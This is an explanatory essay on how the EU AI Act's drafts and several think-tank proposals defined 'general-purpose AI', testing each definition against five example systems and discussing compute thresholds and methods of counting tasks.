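# How "general-purpose AI" is defined in the EU AI Act and in policy writing, and why some safety researchers avoid the term

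## Why the AI Act needed a word for AI without a fixed use

General-purpose artificial intelligence is AI that people can use for many different tasks, rather than a single job. ChatGPT, for example, can draft letters, explain tax forms and write computer code. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), which entered into force on 1 August 2024, places specific duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, and additional duties on those with the most capable models. The meaning of the term changed with almost every draft of the Act. Think tanks and campaign groups proposed rival definitions, and some AI safety researchers avoid the term and write "frontier AI" instead, which roughly means the most capable general models of the day.

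Much of the disagreement is about how broad and capable a system must be to fall under a definition. A low threshold would include a photo-sorting program, while a high one would include only a handful of models from the richest companies.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the first draft of the Act in April 2021. The draft did not contain the term "general-purpose AI". It sorted AI by what people would use it for.

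### Sorting AI by intended purpose

The European Commission wanted to ban uses of AI with an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to leave low-risk uses almost alone. It would allow high-risk uses, which fell in between, if the system met requirements on things such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. According to the *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft Act, the high-risk label depends on a system's intended purpose, "in line with existing product safety legislation".

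A system could be classed as high-risk in two ways. It could be a product that already needs outside inspection, such as a lift or a medical device, or part of the safety equipment of one. Or its purpose could be listed in Annex III, which includes choosing job applicants, scoring creditworthiness and examining asylum claims. The classification depends little on the underlying technique. A program that ranks documents is low-risk if its maker sells it for ranking recipes and high-risk if its maker sells it for ranking CVs.

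Article 3(12) of the draft defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is the company or person that develops or commissions a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes, including the setting and conditions, in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Product law usually works this way. For example, a manufacturer sells a lift for carrying people between floors, and an inspector can check whether the lift does so safely.

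Nobody can run that check on a product sold for any use the buyer chooses. Suppose company A trains a model that can read and write text, and sells access to it for "working with text". Company B builds a CV-screening tool on top. B now provides a high-risk system, so under Article 10 its training data must be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", with suitable statistical properties for the people the tool will be used on. But A collected the data, and B may never have seen it. The Commission partly foresaw this problem and wrote in recital 60 that suppliers of "pre-trained models" should cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that build on them. In practice, B would get whatever cooperation it could negotiate by contract.

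Moving the duties up to A doesn't work well either, because the duties depend on the system's intended purpose. Under Article 9, A would have to test its system against measures appropriate to that purpose, and Article 3(18) defines "performance" as the ability to achieve it. With a purpose as wide as working with text, A would have to test for hiring, credit, asylum and anything else in Annex III that involves text, or argue that none of them counts. The draft also required providers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means predictable use outside the intended purpose, but hardly any use of A's product would fall outside such a wide purpose.

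Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, attribute the problem to path dependence, the tendency of early choices to constrain later ones. The Commission set out its approach in a White Paper in February 2020. OpenAI released GPT-3, then one of the best language models, that June. The Commission published its draft in April 2021 with the approach unchanged. Boine and Rolnick write that adding rules for general-purpose systems to a text built around end uses was like trying to fit a square peg into a round hole.

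### Who could change the draft

Only the Commission can propose an EU law, but it cannot pass one. It sends its draft to the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, which represents the 27 national governments. The two had equal power over the AI Act, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), its summary of the proposal. Each body works out its own amendments. The Council adopted its negotiating position, called a general approach, in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. Negotiators from both then meet in trilogues, where the Commission has no formal say in the decision but provides technical help and has considerable influence. They reached a political deal on 9 December 2023, but Parliament and the Council still had to approve the finished text. The articles of that text are binding, while the recitals,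 numbered paragraphs that come before the articles, create no duties themselves. Recitals explain the lawmakers' intent and can help a court interpret an ambiguous article. A definition can therefore look strict in its article and loose in its recital, or the reverse.

The Council of the EU acted first, adding an article in a 2021 text under which general-purpose AI systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so that selling one would trigger none of the Act's requirements. Lawmakers therefore knew about the gap before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which is when Boine and Rolnick say they discovered it, though ChatGPT certainly made the gap famous.

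### An intended purpose can be a broad one

The Council presented its new article as a clarification, but it looks more like an exception, because under the definition in Article 3(12) a general-purpose system has an intended purpose like any other. Boine and Rolnick also overlook this when they write that GPT-3 had no intended purpose.

Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in a paper that the Commission's research centre lists among its publications, argue that the Act's high-risk systems led readers to think that an intended purpose must be specific. These systems take up most of the Act, and each has a specific purpose, such as assessing creditworthiness. But the definition of intended purpose covers whatever use the provider intends, "regardless of whether that use is general or specific". They also suspect that negotiators formed "general purpose" from "intended purpose", which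 would explain why the two terms sound like opposites.

The misreading is understandable, because the definition includes the words "specific context and conditions of use", and at least one government was unsure about it at the time. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper with Italy's comments on the draft, has this question beside the definition: "Is the objective to be pursued to be specifically addressed?" But those words refer to the details a provider gives in its own documents, and a provider is free to write that its product is for text of any kind. The definition could therefore cover GPT-3, since OpenAI did offer it for some use.

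If a broad system is read as having no intended purpose, it can never be high-risk and escapes the scheme. If it is read as having a broad purpose, it may be high-risk by default, because that purpose includes uses such as hiring and credit. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take the second view. They classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising and examples promote them. The guidelines would not bind anyone even in final form, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a 2026 amendment has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. But they fit the wording of the definition better than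 the Council's 2021 text did. GPT-3's purpose was too broad to classify it by, so Boine and Rolnick were right that it did not fit the scheme.

### Systems, models and computing power

Lawmakers also had to decide whether to regulate AI systems, AI models or both. ChatGPT is an AI system, a finished product that people can use. GPT-3.5 is the AI model that powered it at launch. The model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, adjusted in training to turn an input into a useful output. OpenAI built a chat window and a lot of ordinary software around it. People use "system" and "model" interchangeably in everyday talk, but the distinction matters in law because the two can come from different companies, as with A and B above.

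The final Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, according to Tristan Marcelin's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Act doesn't define "AI model" on its own, and lawyers still argue over where a model stops and a system starts.

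Parliament also adopted the term "foundation model" from research. A group at Stanford University introduced it in August 2021, four months after the Commission's draft, for a model that a developer trains on broad data at scale and that people can then adapt to many tasks. In the first stage, the model typically learns to predict pieces of the data, such as the next word in a sentence, so nobody has to label examples by hand. Adaptation often means fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples of one task. "Foundation model" mainly describes how a model is made, while "general-purpose" describes what people can do with it. Most models that fit one description also fit the other, which is why policy papers use the terms interchangeably.

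The scale of such models is a moving target. In 2019 researchers thought of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, as very large. Four years later Llama 2 had 70 billion. Lawmakers who want a number therefore tend to look at training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that went into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of the kind of numbers computers use for decimals. (It measures an amount here. The similar "FLOPS" is a speed.) A common rule of thumb for language models is

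training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, comes to roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 2 comes to about 8 × 10^23, because its developers trained a smaller model on 2 trillion tokens. The strictest class in the final Act starts, by presumption, above 10^25. As a sign of ability the measure is rough. Better data and better design count too, and Phi-3, a model with only 3.8 billion parameters, outscored much bigger ones on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge.

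### Generality, capability and the older uses of the phrase

Capability is how well a system does a task, and generality is how widely and evenly its abilities are spread across tasks. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, was superb at Go and useless for anything else. Other systems will attempt nearly any task but do all of them badly. A definition can require generality, capability or both, and the systems covered differ greatly depending on which it requires.

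A system can be called general because it performs many distinct tasks, has several broad abilities (language, vision, reasoning), is used in many sectors of the economy, or produces varied outputs. An image classifier performs one task with one ability, so it is narrow in the first two senses, but hospitals, farms and factories may all use it. Whether it is "general-purpose" depends on which sense the drafter meant.

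Before the Act, hardly anyone used the phrase "general-purpose AI system", and those who did meant different things by it. At the modest end, Bennett and Hauser used such language in 2013 for a medical simulation that was not tied to one disease and could predict the results of different treatments. Other writers meant a program that plays several games, or a tool that helps patent examiners with a variety of text work. At the ambitious end, researchers meant machines that match or exceed human abilities and can cope with unfamiliar surroundings and limited resources. That ambition dates back to at least 1959, when Newell, Shaw and Simon reported on a "general problem-solving program".

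The far end is now usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is also an imprecise term but normally implies human-level ability across most intellectual work. No version of the AI Act has required anything near human level for "general-purpose AI", though readers who know the AGI literature can easily take the two terms for synonyms. The abbreviation GPAI causes a smaller confusion because it also stands for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international body that governments founded in 2020. An older policy paper about "GPAI" may well be about the partnership.

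### Five test systems

The easiest way to find the capability bar in a definition is to try it on particular systems. Five of them cover most of the hard cases:

- An image classifier that its maker sells to many industries. It has one task and many kinds of customer, so it catches definitions that confuse a wide market with wide ability.
- A narrow chemistry model that predicts how poisonous a molecule is. A drug company would use it to avoid toxic compounds, and someone else could use it to look for them. It is potentially dangerous without being general.
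- A language model with one billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. It can try to summarise, translate and answer questions, and is often poor at them. Here the trouble is whether attempting a task counts as performing it.
- GPT-3. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word, yet with some adaptation it could translate and write code. It is the system that people had in mind when they first complained about the Commission's draft, and by the standards of 2026 it is weak.
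- A leading model of late 2026. Almost any definition will include it. What matters is how many of the other four come in with it.

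## The Council's definitions, 2021 to 2022

The presidency of the Council of the EU rotates between national governments every six months, and the government that holds it drafts the texts that the others discuss. Slovenia held it in the second half of 2021, and its draft exempted general-purpose AI from the AI Act. France's draft of May 2022 instead gave providers of general-purpose systems most of the duties that apply to high-risk AI. The Czech Republic then softened the French version, and the Council adopted the result as its negotiating position that December. The definition changed little between these drafts, but the systems it covered went from being exempt to being regulated.

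### Slovenia's exemption

Slovenia collected written comments from 18 governments in October 2021. On 29 November it sent out a partial compromise, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Later drafts have the same title, so the dates matter. The compromise defined general-purpose AI systems in recital 70a, not among the Act's binding definitions. The recital covered systems "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as recognising images or speech, generating audio or video, detecting patterns, answering questions and translating.

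Under the new Article 52a, whoever gave a general-purpose system a regulated use took on the duties, rather than the system's seller. Giving it a regulated use included selling it under one's own name for that use or building it into another product. Company B was therefore the provider of its CV-screening tool, and company A had no duties for the underlying text model, whether or not the model was open source. Under the recital, A was expected to cooperate with B "as appropriate", but this left B no better off than under the Commission's draft.

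Companies had good reason to favor a wide definition here. A firm that sold one image classifier to hospitals, farms and border police could call it general-purpose and leave compliance with the Act to its customers. Read literally, Article 52a even exempted the seller of a general chatbot from Article 52, which required providers to let people know they were dealing with a machine.

### France turns the exemption into duties

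On 13 May 2022 the French presidency replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. It explained in the covering note to the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) that it wanted a better balance of duties between providers of general-purpose systems and the providers of high-risk systems who might use them. It also added a binding definition of the term in Article 3(1b), which the Council kept almost word for word.

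Article 4b applied to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The provider would have to manage risks, meet the Act's standards for data, write technical documentation, inform users, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. France left out automatic logging and human oversight, probably because they make little sense until there is a finished product. The provider would check its own compliance, without an outside inspector, and keep the documentation for ten years. It would also have to give companies like B the information they needed to comply, with some protection for trade secrets.

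Many of these requirements still depended on a system's intended purpose. France dealt with that in Article 4b(6), under which the "intended purpose" of a general-purpose system would mean its possible use as high-risk AI. This filled the gap in the Commission's draft, but A would have to prepare for every high-risk use its customers might find.

France proposed two exemptions from the duties in Article 4b. The first covered small and medium-sized companies, which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff and a limited turnover or balance sheet. The second, in Article 4c, covered providers of any size that explicitly excluded high-risk uses in their instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that learned of "statistically significant trends of market misuse" had to take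 measures against them.

The scope of the Article 4c exemption would have depended on how strictly the authorities read it. OpenAI could have excluded CV screening in GPT-3's terms of use, but it would have had trouble denying that someone would screen CVs with it anyway. Hardly any provider of a capable language model could therefore have used the exemption under a strict reading, although a lenient one would have required only a sentence in the terms. The exemption would probably have worked best for the systems that worried lawmakers least. A firm that sells image classifiers to a few dozen factories, for example, would have had a much better case, because it knows its customers and can say what they do with the product.

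### The Czech drafts and the general approach

The Czech Republic took over the Council presidency in July 2022. Its draft of 23 September, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), no longer applied the high-risk requirements directly to general-purpose systems. The Commission would first have to adopt an implementing act, a detailed follow-up rule that national governments vote on in a committee, setting out how each requirement should apply.

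The Czech presidency also dropped the phrase about statistically significant trends, so providers now had to take "all necessary and proportionate measures" against further misuse as soon as they knew of any. Another change stopped large companies from using smaller partner firms to get the small-company exemption. In the next draft, of 19 October, the Council added fines for providers of general-purpose systems who broke the rules. The September text had omitted these fines by mistake.

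The Council of the European Union's final version, dated 25 November 2022, referred to the whole high-risk chapter, whereas France had picked out particular requirements. The Commission was to adapt the chapter's requirements within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. According to the covering note, this would let the governments "keep the final say". The Council had therefore defined general-purpose systems but left their providers' obligations to be settled later.

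The governments' ambassadors agreed on the text unanimously on 18 November. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the general approach on 6 December (Pingen 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). The Council therefore entered negotiations with Parliament with a definition written before the release of ChatGPT, the product people would soon apply it to.

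### What the December 2022 definition covers

Article 3(1b) defines a general-purpose AI system as one "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", regardless of how the provider puts it on the market and even if it is open source. The definition gives nearly the same examples as Slovenia's and ends the list with "and others". It adds that such a system "may be used in a plurality of contexts" and may become part of many other AI systems.

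France replaced Slovenia's "able to perform" with "intended by the provider to perform". This makes the definition easier to apply, since an authority can read the sales brochure instead of testing the system. But the definition sets no standard of performance, because a provider can intend a system to translate even if it translates badly.

The definition in Article 3(1b) also leaves out abilities that the provider did not plan. AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, ran on a customised GPT-3, and players found prompts that got it to do the other things GPT-3 could do. Because its makers intended it as a game, it does not count as a general-purpose system under this definition, even though players could use it as one.

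The new wording is also hard to reconcile with Slovenia's text of November 2021, under which general-purpose systems had no intended purpose. Six months later, the French version defined them by the provider's intention. That is closer to the view of Fernandez Llorca and colleagues that a very broad purpose is still an intended purpose.

The Council did not define "generally applicable functions". The phrase lowers the level of capability required, because "general" describes the function rather than the system. A function is generally applicable if many people have a use for it, so a system with a single ability can qualify when that ability is in wide demand. The only example in Recital 12c, which explains the definition, is "image/speech recognition".

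The plural "functions" doesn't narrow the definition much, even if it means that a system needs at least two, because the examples overlap. An image classifier, for instance, detects patterns in the course of recognising images. People at the time also read the definition as covering systems with a single ability. In *AI Act Impact Survey*, a poll of start-ups and investors, Liebl and Klein (2022) told the investors that general-purpose AI included "any Computer Vision startup that can apply their models to different use cases".

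"Pattern detection" is the widest item on the list. Most of machine learning would fit the description, including spam filters, which detect patterns in e-mails, and fraud detectors, which detect them in payments. The Council's definition of AI does little to narrow this down. Under Recital 6a, machine learning includes logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

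The phrase "plurality of contexts" adds little in the article, where it only describes what a general-purpose system "may" do. In recital 12c it is a condition, because it is part of what the provider must intend, but two contexts, such as a hospital and a farm, are enough to meet it. Neither the article nor the recital mentions the number of tasks, the quality of the results, the size of the model or how its developer trained it.

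An image classifier sold to many industries easily qualifies, because image recognition is first on the list and the maker's advertising would prove that the classifier can be used in a variety of contexts.

The language model with one billion parameters also qualifies if its maker offers it for summarising, translating and answering questions, even if its answers are poor. It would probably not qualify if its maker sold it only to suggest the next word on a phone keyboard. GPT-3 qualifies because OpenAI offered it for almost any text task, and a leading model of late 2026 qualifies for the same reason.

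Only the chemistry model is likely to fall outside the definition. It could be used in many contexts, since drug companies, pesticide makers and regulators all want to know how poisonous a molecule is, but few people would call such a specialised prediction a generally applicable function. Its maker could still describe it as pattern detection, and a lawyer might have to take that argument seriously. The danger that somebody uses the model to look for poisons doesn't affect whether the definition covers it.

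The definition puts the image classifier and the leading model of 2026 in one class, with the same formal duties. Article 4b would not have separated them either, because it depended on whether a system might be put to a high-risk use, and an image classifier can become part of a medical device.

### Whether linear regression counts

*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) criticised the Council's wording as potentially too broad, "possibly including simple methods like linear regression", which fits a straight line to data, for example to predict a flat's rent from its size. Uuk and Gutierrez worked at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and Gutierrez had already co-written a rival definition, so they had a stake in the argument.

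They do not explain how regression would meet the definition, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A line fitted to rents has one use, so it falls outside the definition. A statistics program that finds trends in whatever data its customers load could fall within it, because its provider intends it to detect patterns in many contexts. The Council's list of machine-learning methods includes logistic regression, so it would be hard to argue that linear regression, a close relative, is not machine learning.

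The provider's best defence would be the definition in Article 3(1), which requires an AI system to operate with "elements of autonomy", but that phrase is too vague to rely on. So the criticism seems right about general statistical tools, though not about every product that contains a regression, and the qualifier "possibly" is fair.

### What start-ups thought they were selling

The survey by Liebl and Klein shows how companies understood the term. Liebl and Klein worked at appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes the use of AI, and ran the survey with AI associations in several countries. Between mid-October and mid-November 2022, 113 start-ups from Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden took part. When asked whether their AI system was general-purpose, 45% of the 112 that answered said it was. Another 13% were not sure, according to Uuk and colleagues, which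 leaves about 42% who said no. The survey ended before ChatGPT was released, so the firms were not comparing their systems with it.

The question differed from the Council's definition in two ways. It used Slovenia's wording, a system "able to perform" generally applicable functions, which France had already replaced. It also ended the list of examples with "or others" where the Council had "and others", so one function was clearly enough to qualify. Both differences made it easier to answer yes, though they may not matter much in practice, since a start-up usually intends its product to do what the product can do. The questionnaire also included a warning that providers of general-purpose AI would have to plan for their customers' high-risk uses, which may have put some firms off answering yes.

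There are bigger reasons not to treat 45% as the share of European AI companies that the Act would have covered. About a third of the respondents had not heard of the Act before the survey, and Liebl and Klein did not check how well the others understood it. Nobody had an official count of Europe's AI start-ups, and the estimates Liebl and Klein cite range from about 500 in France, Germany and Sweden to 1,600 across Europe including the UK.

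The figure is better evidence that the definition covered ordinary businesses. The sample included firms that sell a technology to any customer, and the questionnaire gave video analysis and anomaly detection as examples of such technologies. Under the Council's wording, those firms were probably right to answer yes. The 13% who could not tell are harder to dismiss, because they had the definition in front of them.

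Liebl and Klein write that the 45% would be subject to the obligations of general-purpose providers, but many of these firms would have had no duties at first, because France had exempted small and medium-sized companies and the Czech drafts had kept the exemption. Elsewhere they argue that such exemptions don't help, because a start-up wants to grow and would have to redo its work once it was too big to qualify. That worry is reasonable for a company that expects to grow quickly, but much less so for a firm of twelve people that expects to stay small.

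### The objections of industry

Liebl and Klein objected that governments had written the duties with the large models of big technology companies in mind, but that the duties also covered European start-ups. Klein called it reasonable to regulate general-purpose AI, since most large models came from outside the EU, but complained that nobody had assessed the consequences. The Commission had published its impact assessment with the 2021 draft, before the term was in the Act. Björn Hovstadius of AI Sweden, one of the associations behind the survey, added that the mere risk of ending up in the class would put investors off.

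On 30 November 2022, a week before ministers voted, BusinessEurope (2022), which represents national business federations, argued that imposing broad rules on general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach" and departed from the Commission's draft. It predicted that Europe would lose access to products that use general-purpose AI in high-risk areas, and warned that nobody knew how the rules would affect open-source software.

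The point about risk has some force against the definition, since a classifier that sorts fruit does not become more dangerous when its maker starts selling it to a second industry. It has less force against the rules as a whole, because Article 4b covered only systems that might end up in a high-risk use, and Article 4c let providers rule such uses out. The absence of general-purpose AI from the Commission's draft is a weak argument, because that omission was why the Council had to deal with the subject.

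The prediction about lost access was more plausible. Article 4c gave providers an incentive to forbid high-risk uses, so cautious providers would forbid them, leaving company B with fewer models it could lawfully use to build a CV-screening tool. BusinessEurope does not mention Article 4c, but that article is the most likely way for its prediction to come true.

BusinessEurope also asked for a full impact assessment. In its covering note, the Council promised a detailed one, along with a consultation, before the Commission adopted its implementing act. But neither appears in Article 4b itself, and the assessment would have come after the Act was in force, when it could change only how the requirements applied.

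### A wide term for sharing duties

The Council chose a broad term to encourage, in the words of Recital 12c, "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain", meaning among the companies from the one that trains a model to the one that sells the finished product. A later Council paper, which compares the Council's approach with Parliament's rules for foundation models, repeats this aim.

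The low bar makes sense for company B. Suppose B builds a border-control system using a face-recognition component bought from a supplier. To meet the Act's data requirements, B has to know whose faces the supplier trained the component on. Although the component can do only one thing, B needs this information as much as it would need to know about a large language model's training data. If the definition had covered only very capable systems, B would have had to negotiate for the information, as under the Commission's draft.

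This is a good argument for Article 4b(5), which required providers of general-purpose systems to share information with companies like B, but not for Article 4b(1), which went much further by applying the high-risk requirements to those providers too.

Sharing information does not require the term "general-purpose" either. A medical device maker that buys a model that only reads heart rhythms needs the same facts from its supplier as one that buys a general-purpose model. Slovenia's recital had asked for cooperation from anyone who supplied software tools, pre-trained models or data, whether or not they were general-purpose. A definition of generality is needed only for the term's other use, which is to single out systems like GPT-3 for their own rules, and the Council's definition was far too wide for that. The think tanks and campaign groups that proposed other wordings mostly wanted a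 term that could single out such systems.

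## Definitions proposed by think tanks and campaign groups, 2022 to 2023

Between April 2022 and July 2023, think tanks and campaign groups wrote at least six definitions of general-purpose AI for EU lawmakers. Most of the authors thought the Council's definition was too broad. *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms*, an account of an expert roundtable, reports that participants from companies, non-profits and government agencies generally agreed that the draft definition was too broad and vague. They warned that it could criminalise AI development and weaken protection against abuses. But some campaigners liked the Council's broad wording, and one argued that nobody could define the term soundly.

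### Four kinds of generality

Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues (2022) proposed a definition in *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems*, and the European Parliament later adopted similar wording. Three of the five authors worked at the Future of Life Institute. The paper first distinguishes four senses of "general": a system can have many abilities, serve many sectors of the economy (which the paper calls "domains"), do many tasks or produce varied outputs.

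A program that draws a picture from a written description combines two abilities, language and vision, so in that sense it is more general than an image classifier. Covering even one domain is demanding, because a system for education would have to be useful to teachers, parents, administrators and students. A task is more specific than an ability, because it is a particular problem with a goal. Summarising a text is specific enough to be a task, but "processing text" is too vague.

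Systems are often general in one of these ways but not another. Driving a car, for example, is a single task that takes many abilities. The Council's definition covered image classifiers, which are general only across domains, because its key word, "functions", could refer to almost any of the four. Gutierrez and colleagues thought the word was closest in meaning to abilities. They also found it 12 times in the draft Act, with meanings that ranged from working as intended to a person's role.

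*The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems* explains that the definition is based on tasks because machine-learning researchers already divide their work into tasks and test systems on them. An authority could therefore compare two very different systems by the tasks they can do. This seems the right choice for a law that somebody has to enforce, although it leaves open what counts as one task.

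### Tasks that nobody trained the system for

Under the definition by Gutierrez and colleagues, a general-purpose AI system can do several distinct tasks "or be adapted to" do them, and its developer did not train it "intentionally and specifically" for all of those tasks. They explain that developers train a general-purpose system first and choose its tasks afterwards, whereas they choose a fixed-purpose system's tasks before training it.

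The condition about training excludes bundles of narrow programs. A voice assistant that sets alarms, recognises songs and reads out the weather is still a fixed-purpose system if its maker trained a separate model for each job and it can do nothing else.

The institute's definition is easy to meet because it sets no minimum number of tasks and no standard of quality. In May, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) listed nine influential general-purpose systems, including GPT-3. By August, the Future of Life Institute (2022) had extended the list to two dozen, and the additions included BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters. The one-billion-parameter model on a phone is about three times that size, so it would easily qualify.

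Some of the other examples are odd. AlphaStar, which is on both lists, plays only the computer game StarCraft II. MuZero's learning method is general and has worked for chess, Go, shogi and dozens of Atari games, but its developers at DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so each copy is narrow. Gutierrez and colleagues still count MuZero as general-purpose. If a general learning method were enough, logistic regression would also qualify, since anyone can fit it to nearly any data, and they wanted to avoid that kind of result.

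Gutierrez and colleagues name image classification as an example of a fixed-purpose technology, but the words "or be adapted to" in their definition make that hard to defend. Developers routinely take classifiers trained on everyday photographs and fine-tune them to find tumours in scans, a task the original training did not cover. Read literally, the definition could therefore include such classifiers. The condition that a system can do tasks it was not intentionally trained for also becomes harder to check as developers deliberately train models on more tasks. Gato, a DeepMind system they count as general-purpose, learned 604 tasks from examples of each one, so a regulator would have to find a task outside those 604 that it can do.

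In 2023 Campos and Laurent proposed a stricter version of the definition by Gutierrez and colleagues, in a paper whose subtitle refers to risks from "the most generally capable models". They deleted "be adapted to" and "intentionally", and required the tasks to be "valuable". According to Triguero, Molina and colleagues (2023), in *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)*, Campos and Laurent thought that including adaptation made the definition too broad, and their example was BERT. A copy of BERT fine-tuned for translation cannot easily do anything else and poses minimal risk. Under the wording of Gutierrez and colleagues, the original BERT counts as general-purpose because people could adapt it to many tasks.

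Deleting "be adapted to" deals with the image classifier but raises a question about GPT-3, which often needed a few worked examples in the prompt to do a task well. Uuk and colleagues treat such prompting as adaptation. If they are right, GPT-3 could do far fewer tasks without adaptation. It is more natural to call prompting a way of using a system, because it leaves the parameters unchanged, but a legal definition would have to specify whether it counts as adaptation.

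"Valuable" is harder to apply because Campos and Laurent's definition does not specify who must value the task or how much. In practice, the word would probably work as a vague standard of quality. Businesses paid for GPT-3's summaries, but a phone model's garbled summary isn't worth much. Triguero and colleagues object that narrowing the term to the riskiest models would not help the research fields it covers advance. That objection matters for a textbook but is weak against a legal definition, which determines who has duties.

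### Purpose, training data and test scores

Other proposals relied less on training and more on what a provider offers. Gahntz and Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, wrote in 2022 of systems provided "without a specific intended purpose". Such systems can serve many purposes, including some that the provider did not foresee or declare. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues later argued that a company selling a model for "working with text" does have an intended purpose. That purpose is hardly specific, so the Mozilla wording covers the model whether or not they are right.

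The definition is less effective at excluding image classifiers. A firm that sells its classifier to hospitals, farms and border police has not settled on a specific use, and its customers may well find others. A provider could also avoid the definition by naming a narrow purpose in its sales material, whatever else its product can do. AI Dungeon, a game built on GPT-3, would fall outside the definition for that reason.

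Engler and Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, defined general-purpose AI systems by how developers make them. Their September 2022 definition requires "training on especially large datasets to perform many tasks". This training should make the systems well suited to more specific tasks through transfer learning, which means reusing what a model has learned on one task to learn another. The definition fits the subject of their paper, the AI value chain, in which one company trains a large model and another adapts it.

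Dataset size is a poor guide to ability, though. Developers now train small models on enormous amounts of text. TinyLlama, for example, has 1.1 billion parameters but was trained on about 3 trillion tokens, ten times as many as GPT-3. A model small enough to run on a phone could therefore meet this part of the definition more easily than GPT-3 does. A system that learns by playing against itself in a simulator may have no large dataset. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *AI Act Trilogue*, the Future of Life Institute's position paper for the final negotiations, made that objection to a similar phrase in Parliament's text.

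In April 2022, Moës of The Future Society, another non-profit that works on AI policy, had made the most exact proposal. He wanted to count as general-purpose any system that scored "above x%" on a European test suite for generality, run by a European Benchmarking Institute. Neither the suite nor the institute existed, and he left x open. In the meantime, he suggested counting systems that people could reasonably foresee carrying out a broad range of tasks, for example ten or more, "without substantial modification". The tasks would come from an official EU list, which did not exist either.

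Moës's proposal is the only one of these that includes a number, and he openly stated which numbers someone still had to choose. "Reasonably foreseen" also improves on the Council's "intended by the provider", because a provider can't avoid being covered by keeping quiet about what its system can do. The table applies each proposal to the five test systems.

| Proposal | Image classifier | Chemistry model | One-billion-parameter language model | GPT-3 | Leading model of late 2026 |
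|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gutierrez and colleagues: tasks outside its training | Meant to be out, but fine-tuning may bring it in | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gahntz and Pershan: no specific purpose | Probably | No | Yes, if sold for open-ended use | Yes | Yes |
| Engler and Renda: large datasets, many tasks | Probably not | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Campos and Laurent: valuable tasks | No | No | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
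| Moës: about ten listed tasks | Depends on the list | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Moës: score on a test suite | No | No | Depends on x | Depends on x | Yes |

The phone model qualifies, or probably qualifies, under four of the six definitions. Most of these authors set out to narrow the Council's definition, and they did so mainly by excluding single-purpose products, while excluding few weak language models.

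None of the proposals covers the chemistry model, which could help somebody find poisons. Brakel and Uuk do want the law to cover systems that can create dangerous chemicals, and they cite ChemCrow, a project in which chemists gave a large language model chemistry tools so that it could plan how to make molecules. Their definition would cover ChemCrow because its underlying language model is general, but it would exclude a program that only predicts toxicity, however dangerous that program was.

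### Counting tasks

All these definitions require a way to tell one task from another. Uuk and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Future of Life Institute's definition, examined four tests that might help. They wanted a test that was practical for companies and authorities, was flexible enough to cover vision, speech and robotics as well as language, and would still work as technology changed.

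The simplest test is quantity. An authority lists tasks, sets a threshold and counts how many of the tasks a system can do. Uuk and colleagues looked at several existing lists. O*NET, an American database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements and also groups work into about 300 broader activities, such as analysing data or coaching others. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks, including identifying the legal moves in a chess position and evaluating a random Boolean expression.

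Whether a system counts as general-purpose depends heavily on the list of tasks. Each of O*NET's 300 activities corresponds to 65 task statements on average. If the EU counted task statements, a system that could do a sixth of one activity would meet Moës's bar of ten, but if it counted activities, the same system would not have completed even one. More generally, splitting every task on a list into k smaller ones multiplies a system's count by k, although the system has not changed.

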